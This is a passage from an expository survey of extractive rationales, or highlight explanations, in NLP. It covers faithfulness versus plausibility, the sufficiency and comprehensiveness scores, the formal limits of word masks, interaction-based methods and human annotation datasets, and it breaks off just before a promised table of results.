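# Extractive rationales in NLP: supporting text, combined facts, and reasons outside the input

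## What an extractive rationale is

In natural language processing (NLP), an extractive rationale consists of words, phrases or sentences from the input text that a person or a program offers as the reason for a model's output. The model's task is usually to classify a text. For example, it might label a film review positive or negative, or decide whether a document supports a claim.

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a survey of explanation datasets, uses a one-line film review that will serve as an example throughout. The review begins "this film is extraordinarily horrendous" and ends "and I'm not going to waste any more words on it". Its label is negative, and an obvious rationale is "extraordinarily horrendous".

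Formally, the rationale is a binary mask, a row of zeros and ones with one entry for each token (a word or a piece of a word). If each of the review's sixteen words counts as one token, the mask for "extraordinarily horrendous" is 0001100000000000. Many methods first score each token's importance, for instance by deleting the token and measuring how much the output changes, and then build the mask from the few highest-scoring tokens.

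### Names and neighbours

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, called such a selection an "extractive rationale", and the name is still used. Fact-checking researchers call the marked passages "evidence". When answering a question requires several passages, the sentences needed are called "supporting facts". Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses the term "highlight explanations".

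Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, also prefer the term "highlight" and argue against widespread use of "rationale". They object that the word already refers to several different things in the field, and that "rationalization" attributes human intent to the selection of words, although a model's selection process is not guaranteed to work that way. They trace the usage to work on human annotation by Zaidan and colleagues in 2007, where people were justifying their own labels.

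The first complaint, that the word is ambiguous, still holds. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, use "rationale" for newly written sentences, and *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) notes that natural-language explanations are often called rationales. Readers who see "rationale" alone in a recent paper have to check which kind it is. Adding "extractive" removes that ambiguity, but the term still suggests intent. Below, "extractive rationale" and "highlight" mean the same thing, and neither implies that a model intended anything by it.

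The other two kinds of explanation are free-text and structured. Wiegreffe and Marasović illustrate free-text explanations with an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the first sentence a white race dog runs on the track, in the second a white race dog runs around his yard, and the pair is labeled a contradiction.

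- A highlight could mark "track" and "yard".
- A free-text rationale is an explanation in new sentences, with no restriction to the words of the input. The one in the dataset reads: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard."
- A structured explanation has a required form, such as a chain of facts. Here the chain might run: the dog is on a race track; race tracks are not in yards; so the dog is not in his yard.

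The free-text sentence and the middle link of the chain state a fact about the world that neither input sentence contains. The highlight omits this fact, so the reader has to supply it. Most readers will do so without noticing, which is partly why highlights seem more complete than they are.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be good in two separate ways. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model used to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people. The opinion piece *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), argues that the two must be kept separate, because many papers had measured one and claimed to have shown the other.

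Suppose a model has learned from a skewed collection of reviews that those containing "I'm" are usually negative, and it labels the film review negative on that basis alone. Highlighting "extraordinarily horrendous" would then be plausible but unfaithful. A faithful rationale would highlight "I'm", which no reader would accept as a reason to call the review negative.

Jacovi and Goldberg's paper on social attribution describes a less tidy case. In a hypothetical system, one part selects words from a review and the other labels the review from those words only. The reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The first part already predicts "negative" because of the word "Iran" (replacing it with "Hawaii" flips the label). But it was rewarded in training for imitating human highlights, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason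 for disliking something, so it selects "disappointed" instead. The second part then labels the review "negative" based on that word. The highlight is faithful in the narrow sense that the second part had no other input, but it omits the word that determined the label.

How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on who reads it. The opinion piece gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome for that judge.

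Asking people whether a highlight looks right therefore doesn't test faithfulness. As Jacovi and Goldberg put it, if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. The common practice of counting how many of a model's marked words human annotators also marked measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, since any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out and a determined critic can always find a counterexample.

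### Three requirements and two scores

Researchers mostly agree on three properties of a good highlight. Compactness means the highlight is short and coherent. Sufficiency means the highlighted text alone yields the same output. Comprehensiveness means the highlight includes all the evidence for the output, so the remaining text no longer supports that output.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) turns these into mathematical conditions. X is the whole text, R is the rationale, Rᶜ is the remaining text and Y is the label.

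- Sufficiency: p(Y | R) = p(Y | X). The rationale gives the same probabilities over labels as the whole text.
- Comprehensiveness: H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the leftover text must leave at least h more uncertainty about the label than the rationale does.
- Compactness: Σ zᵢ ≤ s and Σ |zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁| ≤ c, where zᵢ is the mask entry for word i. The first sum counts marked words. The second counts switches between marked and unmarked text, so it penalises scattered single words.

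In the film review, "extraordinarily horrendous" has two marked words and two switches. Also marking "waste any more words on it" raises the totals to eight marked words and three switches.

Those conditions describe an ideal. To grade an actual highlight, researchers usually turn to two scores from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that give rationales. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the label it predicted on the full text, and keep that label fixed throughout. Then:

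sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(full text with the rationale removed)

The field still uses the name "sufficiency" for a score that is confusingly lower when a rationale is more sufficient. A low sufficiency score is good because it means the model's confidence barely fell when it saw only the rationale, while a high comprehensiveness score is good because it means confidence fell a lot when the rationale was removed.

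Here are both scores for the film review, with invented probabilities. On the full text the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.98.

| Marked words | p, marked words alone | p, marked words removed | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "extraordinarily horrendous" | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| the same, plus "waste any more words on it" | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
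| "this film is" | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.46 | −0.01 |
| the whole review | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.48 |

The first highlight scores very well on sufficiency and poorly on comprehensiveness. Removing its two words leaves the clause about not wasting any more words on the film, which still sounds negative. The second highlight also includes that clause, and the remaining text ("this film is and I'm not going to") gives the model almost no evidence of sentiment. The third highlight does badly on both measures. Its comprehensiveness is negative because removing the marked words made the model slightly more confident.

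The last row shows why the compactness requirement is needed. Marking the whole review gives the best value in both columns but explains nothing. Neither formula penalizes length, so anyone comparing highlights has to fix or report how much text each one marks.

A low comprehensiveness score is also ambiguous. The highlight may have missed the words the model relied on, or the text may contain the same reason twice. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe a text in which "great" appears more than once and an annotator marks only one occurrence. The marked word is a valid justification, but the model can still use the other "great" after the marked one is removed. They conclude that sufficiency is necessary for a highlight, whereas comprehensiveness is only a way to make faithfulness measurable.

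The two scores can rank the same pair of highlights in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a small artificial model that has four input features. On a probability scale, marking features 2 and 3 gives a sufficiency of 0.65 and a comprehensiveness of 0.75, while marking features 3 and 4 gives 0.70 and 0.95. Lower sufficiency is better, so that score favours the first choice, but higher comprehensiveness is better, which favours the second. The example doesn't show how often such reversals happen with real text, but because they are possible, a claim that one highlight is "more faithful" than another needs to name the score.

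Both scores have another weakness, which *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) raises for sufficiency. Deleting words can produce inputs unlike anything in the model's training data, such as "this film is and I'm not going to". When confidence falls on such an input, the score alone cannot show whether the cause is the missing evidence or the broken sentence.

### Two questions

So far we have assumed that the reason for the label is somewhere in the text and can be marked. This is true of the film review, but two kinds of case make the assumption questionable.

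The first is compositional reasoning, which means reaching an answer by performing some operation on two or more pieces of information. Suppose a passage says that a director was born in 1950 and a composer in 1962, and the question is which of them is older. A highlight can mark both years, but the comparison between them is not in the text, so the highlight may not explain the answer. Sun describes a related gap in fact-checking, where marking "Rodney", "California" and "USA" as separate words does not show that the Rodney in the claim corresponds to the Rodney in the evidence. Some newer methods therefore score pairs or groups of tokens. Explanations that score words one at a time also rely on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently of the others, which Jacovi and Goldberg state but do not endorse. This assumption fails in the birth-year example because the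 answer depends on both years together.

The second kind of case is a reason outside the input, one that isn't stated anywhere in the given text. Wiegreffe and colleagues give a multiple-choice question about what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do. The right answer is "have fun", because eating a hamburger with friends usually means having a good time, but that isn't stated in the question. The reason may also be an absence. A comment counts as harmless because it contains no insult, and an absent insult can't be highlighted. Or the reason may be an association the model learned in training, such as the one between "Iran" and bad reviews, which isn't in the text even though the word "Iran" is.

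Wiegreffe and colleagues hold that extractive rationales "necessarily fall short" for questions that call for common sense or inference. They support this with examples, but their experiments concern free-text rationales, so the claim needs testing. Whether a highlight falls short also depends on whether it is meant to locate the text the model needed or to explain why that text leads to the answer. A model given only "hamburger with friends" and the answer options might still choose "have fun" with high confidence. The highlight would then have located the needed text and earned an excellent sufficiency score without explaining why that text leads to the answer.

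These questions need different kinds of evidence. Formal arguments establish what a mask can express for any model. Annotation studies record what people mark when asked for the supporting text. Benchmark scores and experiments that train models to select their own rationales provide evidence of how much the models depend on the marked words, subject to the problems with deletion already described. Controlled tests on reasoning tasks isolate the combining of facts or the need for outside knowledge, and measurements on large language models check whether findings from smaller classifiers also hold for them. Only experiments with readers can show whether marked text helps anyone understand or check an answer.

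## What a selection of words can and cannot express

Highlights have some limits no matter which model is used or how well the words are chosen. A mask has entries only for tokens, so it cannot represent a relation between two marked words or anything that isn't a word in the text.

### Parts without the operation

Take again the passage in which a director was born in 1950 and a composer in 1962, and ask three questions about it:

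- Who is older? (The director.)
- How many years apart were they born? (Twelve.)
- Were both born before 1900? (No.)

The words "1950" and "1962" support all three answers, so the same mask works for each. But the mask doesn't show that a model has to compare the years to find out who is older, subtract them to get twelve, and check them against 1900 for the last question.

The question is part of the input too, so a highlight could include "older" or "apart". This helps a little, because "older" names the relation, but it doesn't state the rule that the person with the earlier birth year is older. A faulty model that applied the rule backwards and answered "the composer" would still highlight "older", "1950" and "1962", so the highlight would not reveal the mistake.

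A model needs both birth years to tell who is older, but either year alone is enough to answer the question about 1900, because it shows that the two people were not both born before then. Highlighting both years doesn't indicate whether the model needed both or only one.

Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) similarly complain in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* that question-answering datasets typically contain the sentences that support an answer "but not how they combine".

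### Two cues, three rules

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can recover some of what the mask leaves out. Suppose a model's label depends on two cues, both present in the text, and a deleted cue counts as absent. Depending on its rule, the model gives the label a probability of 1 when both cues are present, when at least one is present, or when the number present is even (including zero). Otherwise, it gives the label a probability of 0.

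Each cell in the table gives the sufficiency score, then the comprehensiveness score. The scores were calculated for this report from the two formulas, not taken from a published source.

| Rule | Both cues marked | One cue marked | Nothing marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues required | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Either cue enough | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Even number of cues | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

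The pair of cues gets the best possible scores, 0 and 1, whether both cues are required or either one is enough. Scoring only the pair therefore can't distinguish "and" from "or". Scoring a single cue as well can, because it gets 1 and 1 under "and" but 0 and 0 under "or".

Under the even rule, marking both cues scores no better than marking nothing, even though deleting either cue alone would flip the label. Double negatives behave roughly like this. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns the model's score from positive to negative. Masking "fails" as well would presumably turn it positive again, so a highlight of "never fails" could get a poor comprehensiveness score even though the model depends on both words.

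Identifying the rule requires observing the model's behavior on several versions of the text. Two cues give only four versions, but the sixteen-word film review has 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

### Minimal sufficient subsets

One formal response is to find the minimal sufficient subset. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a set of words on which the model gives (almost) the same output as on the full text, and no smaller part of which does the same. In the two-cue example, the pair is the minimal sufficient subset if both cues are required. If either cue is enough, there are two such subsets, each containing one cue. Under the even rule, the minimal sufficient subset is empty.

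So a full list of these subsets distinguishes the three rules, but a single subset may not. If a method returns only the first cue, the reader can't tell whether the second is an equally good alternative or irrelevant. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a hand-written model that rates the taste of a beer. It gives the review "Tastes good, refreshing" a score of 0.6, and "Tastes" plus either adjective is enough for that score. Many methods return only one of these two subsets. They mention one method that returns several subsets, but only ones with no words in common, so it would miss the second subset here because both contain "Tastes".

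The main alternative is to give each word a number. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding that word to every possible selection of the other words. Another of the hand-written models returns 0.9 for a review containing "very good", otherwise 0.7 for "nice", otherwise 0.6 for "good", and otherwise 0. Given "The movie was good, it was actually nice", it returns 0.7 because of "nice". The Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". From those values alone, a reader can't tell whether the model needs both words or whether "good" is redundant.

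In the two-cue example, each cue gets a Shapley value of 0.5 whether both are required or either is enough. Under the even rule, each gets 0 because adding it raises the output as often as it lowers it.

Sometimes neither kind of explanation is adequate. A third model adds up its scores for a beer's appearance, smell and taste, and caps the total at 1. The review is "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste." Appearance contributes 1, smell 0.6 and taste −0.6, so smell and taste cancel and the total is 1. The minimal sufficient subset is "amazing" and "appearance", which doesn't show that smell and taste cancel. The Shapley values cover the other words too, but they are 0.15 for "smell" and 0.03 for "taste", although the model treats these aspects identically. A reader with both explanations could work out that the good smell and the bad taste cancel.

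Each of these models is a few lines of rules, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they are. Camburu and colleagues expect the failures to persist in neural networks, which sometimes rely on simple combinations of words, but they did not test this. The expectation seems reasonable, since a network that has learned a simple rule raises the same problem as the rule itself.

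### How hard it is to find the smallest one

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses a stricter definition of sufficiency, in which a subset is sufficient only if fixing its features guarantees the same prediction when the other features vary within a set range. This guarantee covers every allowed alternative to a word, while deleting the word tests only one. Under this definition, the empty subset is no longer sufficient for the even rule, because letting either cue vary could flip the label. The subset must now include both cues, so the selection can't distinguish the even rule from the rule that requires both.

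*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) also distinguishes between a sufficient subset that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed and the smallest sufficient subset. A method that drops features one at a time finds a subset of the first kind, but it may not be the smallest.

Whether anyone can find the smallest subset in reasonable time depends on how the model combines its features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) starts with neural additive models, which compute a score by adding up one function per feature. Such a model can require both cues or accept either, depending on its threshold, but it can't follow the even rule. For these models, the number of checks needed to find the smallest guaranteed subset grows only linearly with the number of features.

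They then let some of the added functions depend on several features at once:

F(x) = b + Σ f_T(x_T)

Here b is a constant, each T is a small group of features, and f_T depends only on that group. Refaeli and colleagues prove that finding the smallest guaranteed subset is now as hard as it is for neural networks in general, even if the size of the groups is capped. Under standard assumptions about computational complexity, the worst case takes an exponential number of checks, each itself a hard problem.

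This is a worst-case result, and they identify two ways to avoid it. One is to use models with few groups and little overlap between them. The other is to strengthen the definition of sufficiency, and their example of this shows what a mask can hide.

Three features have the values 1, 0 and 1. One function depends on the first two features, another on the last two, and the score is their sum. The functions give −2 and 3 when the middle feature is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The total is 1 either way, so the first and third features are sufficient and the explanation omits the middle one, although it strongly affects both functions. The stronger definition of sufficiency allows the middle feature to take a different value in each function. The total can then fall to −4, so the explanation has to include the middle feature.

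### Reporting groups instead of a mask

Another approach reports which groups of words act together, instead of a flat mask. An AND interaction is an effect that appears only when every word in a group is present, and an OR interaction appears when any of them is. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) requires the effects to add up to the model's output on every one of the 2ⁿ masked versions of an n-word text. There can be up to 2ⁿ interactions of each type, so the method looks for a short list that still fits these outputs.

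Even a perfect fit doesn't settle which operation the model performs. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) shows that the effects can match every output however one divides that output between an AND part and an OR part. For example, the two-cue model that accepts either cue can be described completely by one OR effect of 1, or by three AND effects of 1 for each cue and −1 for the pair. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) proves that an OR interaction becomes an AND interaction if one swaps the roles of masked and unmasked words. Given a way of masking, the model determines the outputs on the four versions of the text, but calling its rule "and" or "or" is partly a choice to use the shortest description.

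The SPEX method makes the search for groups practical on longer inputs, up to about 1,000 words or sentences. It assumes that only a few interactions matter and tests selected masked versions of the input instead of all of them. On one multi-passage question with 128 sentences, it found that the strongest three-way interaction was among the three sentences that people had labeled as necessary. The method takes around 20,000 runs of the model. *ProxySPEX* (2025) needs about a tenth as many because it uses the fact that a large interaction in a language model usually comes with smaller ones among the same words.

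A mask cannot show that three sentences act together. A method that does show this still doesn't identify the operation that combines them. For the birth-year question, such a method might assign a large score to the pair "1950" and "1962", but that score is equally consistent with comparing the years and with subtracting them.

### When the reason is not in the text

In the cases so far, the text contained all the pieces but not their combination. The reason for a label can also be missing from the text entirely, and it matters what kind of reason is missing.

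The reason for a label can be an absence, as when a comment is harmless because it contains no insult. If the model also treats an empty text as harmless, then every highlight of that comment, including an empty one, gets a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0. Minimal sufficient subsets don't single out any part of the comment either. The minimal subset is empty by the deletion test, and it is the entire comment by the stricter test, because any word left free to vary could turn into an insult. Neither answer is wrong, since the absence is a property of the whole text.

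Wiegreffe and Marasović give an example from natural language inference. The first sentence describes a shirtless man wearing white shorts, and the second describes a man in white shorts running on the sidewalk. The pair is neutral because the first sentence doesn't mention running or a sidewalk. An annotator can mark "running on the sidewalk" in the second sentence but can't mark its absence from the first. Fact-checking has the same problem with claims labeled "not enough information", because no passage can support that label. DeYoung and colleagues left those claims out when they added the FEVER fact-checking dataset to their benchmark. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a trained system can also rely on absences, by treating one class as the default and assigning it whenever it finds no sign of the others.

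**Background knowledge.** The race-dog example depends on the fact that race tracks aren't usually in yards, which the input doesn't state. *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) gives a harder example: "the city government denied the protesters a permit because they feared violence". "They" means the city government because governments sometimes fear violence from protesters and the reverse doesn't fit, but no part of the sentence states this.

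Narang and colleagues' conclusion that tasks like this one are "largely incompatible" with extractive explanations is slightly too strong.

Changing "feared" to "advocated" makes "they" refer to the protesters. Highlighting "feared" would therefore usefully identify the word the answer depends on, but it wouldn't explain why the answer depends on that word.

**Something learned in training.** Kang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini an altered version of the trolley problem, the puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley to save five people. In their version, the trolley is heading away from the five, and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. Asked whether it is true or false that "you should not pull the lever", the model wrongly chose "false" 92.1% of the time. Shapley-style scores attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction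 among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever".

Kang and colleagues suggest that the model has overfitted to the original puzzle. This is plausible, but it relies on their own knowledge of the puzzle, which isn't in the prompt. The marked words trigger the error. To establish what the model learned, researchers need evidence from other inputs, such as the swap of "Iran" for "Hawaii" in Jacovi and Goldberg's film review, or from the training data.

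### "Strictly less general"

Narang and colleagues call extraction "strictly less general" than free text. This is correct as a claim about form, because a system that writes freely can copy any phrase an extractive system could select, and it can also write "governments sometimes fear violence from protesters", which an extractive system can't. *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner* (2022) similarly ranks retrieved passages as less expressive than trees of reasoning steps.

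Free-text explanations can express more than a selection of words, but they can also be false or irrelevant. Narang and colleagues found such explanations even among those written by people. For a question about what one fills with ink to print, the answer was "printer" and the recorded explanation was "health complications". Their model wrote its extractive explanations word by word, so they had to match each one to the input and discard the rare ones that didn't appear there. A true mask needs no such check because it can only mark words in the input. Unlike free text, it guarantees that the words came from the input, but not that the model used them.

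### Evidence, not a full account

Defenders of highlights can answer that highlights were never meant to be complete explanations. DeYoung and colleagues define rationales as "snippets that support outputs", and Jacovi and Goldberg describe a highlight as an incomplete description of how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg make this limited claim precise with a procedure in which the model first predicts a label from the full text. A selector then picks some words, and the system verifies that the model predicts the same label from those words alone. The selected words are evidence for a decision already made and need not include everything the model used to make it.

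This reply does answer the objection that the rationale is incomplete. If "1950" and "1962" are offered only as evidence for a subtraction, it would be odd to fault them for not showing the subtraction itself.

The two-cue rules show how much the verification guarantees. If both cues are required, only a highlight containing both passes, so a pass is informative. If either cue is enough, a highlight with one cue passes and the reader learns nothing about the other. Under the even rule, an empty highlight passes. For the harmless comment, every possible highlight passes, even one containing only "the" or "of". Verification is therefore least informative when the reason is an absence. Jacovi and Goldberg recognize that many highlights can satisfy their condition, so they also require the chosen words to be meaningful evidence, but for an absence there are no such words to choose.

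### What readers fill in

People also leave things out of their explanations. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, imagine someone asking why Bert is wearing shorts. "Because he is in Malta" is a good answer, even though the listener has to know that Malta is warm and that people wear light clothes in warm places. By the same standard, "track" and "yard" might be a sufficient explanation for anyone who knows what a race track is.

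Free-text explanations can also be selective. Kunz and Kuhlmann had raters examine GPT-4's answers to a sample of 200 instructions. The raters agreed that 137 answers contained an explanation and that 79 of those explanations listed contributing factors, which Kunz and Kuhlmann treat as a form of selectivity. They also wanted to count how often explanations rely on common sense, but dropped the question after a preliminary study because raters often disagreed about what counted.

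Bert's friend and the listener share their knowledge of Malta, but a reader can't be sure that a model shares the reader's knowledge. A reader who sees "track" and "yard" will supply the fact about race tracks. The model may instead have learned that two different place words usually mean a contradiction, a shortcut that would fail on "track" and "stadium". The highlight is the same in both cases, so the reader feels they have understood it either way.

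Readers can't always tell how a system combined the facts it marked. Suppose a system refuses a loan and marks the applicant's income and debts. It may have subtracted one from the other, divided one by the other, or compared each with a fixed limit. Applicants who want to know what to change need to know which of these it did, and they can't work that out from general knowledge.

### Enlarging the input

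If the missing fact isn't in the text, a system can retrieve a sentence stating it from a reference work or generate one, add it to the input, and then mark it. For example, once "race tracks are not usually in yards" is in the input, a highlight can include it. Narang and colleagues describe a 2019 system by Rajani and colleagues that added text this way but didn't mark it. One model generated an explanation for a common-sense question, and a classifier then answered using both the question and the explanation, with a substantial gain in accuracy.

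This is the most effective of the replies, at least for background knowledge. It works less well for the other reasons outside the text. A system could add "this comment contains no insult", but that sentence is the judgment that needed explaining, and whatever wrote it now needs an explanation too. Adding a sentence about the trolley problem wouldn't show that the model was already relying on that problem.

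Highlights also can't fully show how facts combine, even when the input contains every fact needed. Dalvi and colleagues built a dataset of 1,840 entailment trees for grade-school science questions, which took about 20 minutes per question. Each tree starts from given facts, combines them into intermediate conclusions, and ends with the answer. In their easiest task, the model receives only the facts it needs, but the intermediate conclusions are by definition new sentences that aren't in the input. For example, one step combines the rule that a reflective object reflects light with the fact that a mirror is a reflective object, and concludes that a mirror reflects light. A highlight can mark both premises but not the conclusion.

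A system could write each conclusion back into the input and mark the premises again at the next step. The series of highlights would then form a tree of extracted premises and generated conclusions, but it still wouldn't state why each conclusion follows. Adding the reason as another sentence ("if a kind of thing reflects light, so does each example of it") gives the model another premise, which it still has to apply to the mirror. An explanation eventually has to rely on the reader to see that a step follows, and the system's designers can choose where that happens by adding to the input.

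## What people mark when asked for the supporting text

An incomplete highlight can still carry useful information. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked annotators to mark the phrases in film reviews that justified calling a review positive or negative. For a positive review, these were the words "that would tell someone to see the movie". Annotators had to mark enough to be convincing, but they could skim plot summaries and were told not to go out of their way to mark everything.

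One of the researchers marked 1,800 reviews in this way, with an average of 8.55 phrases per review, always in support of the label the review already had. Zaidan and colleagues then used the marks to train a support vector machine, which in this case gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. For each marked phrase they made a contrast example, a copy of the review with that phrase deleted. Training then had to satisfy an extra condition, with some violations allowed at a cost:

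y(w · x − w · v) ≥ μ

Here x is the review, v is the copy without the phrase, w holds the word weights, y is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and μ is a margin. The condition requires the classifier to be more confident about the full review than about the copy. This classifier uses only which words occur, so the difference depends only on words that no longer appear anywhere in the review after the deletion. Each mark therefore pushes the combined weight of a few words towards the label.

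With 1,600 training reviews, the marks raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, cutting errors by about a third. Marking only half of the reviews raised it to 91.7%.

Zaidan and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on parts of the reviews. Deleting the marked phrases from the training reviews lowered accuracy, so the marks covered much of the useful evidence. Keeping only the marked phrases lowered accuracy even more, but that classifier was trained on fragments and tested on complete reviews.

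### What the instructions ask for

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, collected explanations for about 570,000 sentence pairs from a natural language inference dataset. Annotators received the two sentences and the label, marked the words they considered essential, and then wrote an explanation. They had to focus on the non-obvious elements and not on words that the second sentence simply repeats. The other marking rules depended on the label, and *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) sets them out:

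- For entailment, annotators had to mark at least one word in the first sentence, and could also mark words in the second.
- For contradiction, they had to mark at least one word in each sentence.
- For neutral pairs, they had to mark at least one word in the second sentence and could not mark any in the first.

The written explanation had to reuse at least half of the marked words and include some unmarked ones. Camburu and colleagues believed that a correct explanation "would need to articulate a link between the keywords". In one pair, an adult holds a stick in the first sentence and walks away empty-handed in the second. The link in the explanation is that holding a stick means using one's hands. So Camburu and colleagues didn't expect the marked words to explain the label by themselves.

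Other widely used datasets asked for different things:

- **FEVER** contains claims to check against Wikipedia. Crowd workers marked the sentences that support or refute each claim.
- **MultiRC** contains questions that need two to four sentences of a passage. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, its creators collected the marks to check that each question really needed several sentences, not to explain the answers.
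- **CoS-E** contains multiple-choice questions that call for common sense. Crowd workers marked words in the question and then wrote an explanation. Quality control was looser than for e-SNLI, and the explanation "rivers flow trough valleys" appears with 529 different questions, probably because of a single worker.
- **Evidence Inference** contains full reports of medical trials, with an average length of 4,761 tokens. Experts marked the passages showing whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change some outcome.
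- **HateXplain** contains 20,148 texts for hate-speech classification. Three crowd workers marked phrases in each one.

Papers that introduce such datasets usually paraphrase their instructions instead of printing them. Wiegreffe and Marasović list some of the words used in these instructions, such as "essential", "useful", "relevant" and "supporting", and warn that these differences affect what people mark. DeYoung and colleagues made a larger change in wording when they hired new annotators for three datasets and asked them to mark all the evidence. For two of these, the film reviews and Evidence Inference, they report how much text the original and the new annotators marked. The last column in this table was calculated for this report from their counts.

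| Dataset and request | Share of text marked | Marked passages per item |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, original marks | 7.45% | 7.6 |
| Film reviews, all evidence | 19.10% | 11.8 |
| Evidence Inference, original marks | 1.38% | 1.3 |
| Evidence Inference, all evidence | 4.47% | 5.0 |

The wording may not explain the whole difference, because the second round also had different annotators and fewer documents. Zaidan and colleagues compared the marks of four people, whose averages ranged from 5.02 to 11.36 phrases per review, so a change of annotators could account for the extra phrases in the film reviews. The rise from 1.3 to 5.0 passages in the medical reports is harder to explain that way.

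Researchers often can't tell from a dataset's description whether its marks are complete. DeYoung and colleagues class FEVER's marks as more or less comprehensive, but Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, expect them not to be. The same paper describes MultiRC's marks as comprehensive in one place and non-comprehensive in another. If researchers use incomplete human marks as an answer key, a model loses points for marking valid evidence that the annotator skipped.

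### How far annotators agree

DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The BoolQ dataset in the table contains yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles.

| Dataset | Kappa | Annotators per document | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.618 | 3 | 199 |
| CoS-E | 0.619 | 2 | 100 |
| Film reviews | 0.712 | 2 | 96 |
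| MultiRC | 0.728 | 2 | 99 |
| e-SNLI | 0.743 | 3 | 9,807 |
| FEVER | 0.854 | 2 | 24 |

DeYoung and colleagues describe this agreement as substantial or better, but the best figure comes from only 24 documents. For BoolQ, the film reviews and e-SNLI, they compared each annotator with the majority vote, which apparently included that annotator's own vote. This makes agreement look higher than comparing independent annotators would. For FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, members of the research team marked a sample and compared it with the existing marks. Evidence Inference has no figure because only one medical professional marked each document in the new round.

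Zaidan and colleagues used a more lenient measure that counted two phrases as a match if they overlapped at all. By this measure, other annotators had also marked 91.4% of the phrases chosen by the annotator who marked the fewest, and 75.5% of those chosen by the annotator who marked the most. Annotators mostly agreed on the obvious phrases and differed in how many more they added.

The annotators sometimes disagreed about what a phrase supported. One marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason to call a review positive, while another marked part of the same passage as a reason to call it negative.

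Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, treat the marks as a noisy trace of the annotator's reasons. An annotator may mark an unimportant word to avoid stopping in the middle of a phrase, or mark only a few of the strongest phrases when there are many to choose from. Their model learns separate settings for each annotator, which they found useful. They ask annotators to mark stretches of text instead of rating individual words because a word may be informative only in combination with others.

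Nearly all of this evidence concerns English. When Wiegreffe and Marasović surveyed 65 explanation datasets in 2021, they knew of only one that wasn't in English.

### Testing people's marks on accurate models

If people mark everything that matters, an accurate model should be able to reach the same label from the marked words alone. Carton and colleagues tested this on six datasets: the film reviews, e-SNLI, FEVER, MultiRC, WikiAttack and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). WikiAttack contains Wikipedia comments, 1,049 of which have marks showing personal attacks. SST contains short snippets from film reviews but no marked reasons, so Carton and colleagues derived highlights from people's sentiment ratings of individual phrases.

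They trained four kinds of classifier on the full texts. RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, was the most accurate. They report sufficiency as one minus the fall in confidence, but the numbers below are the fall itself, so lower is still better.

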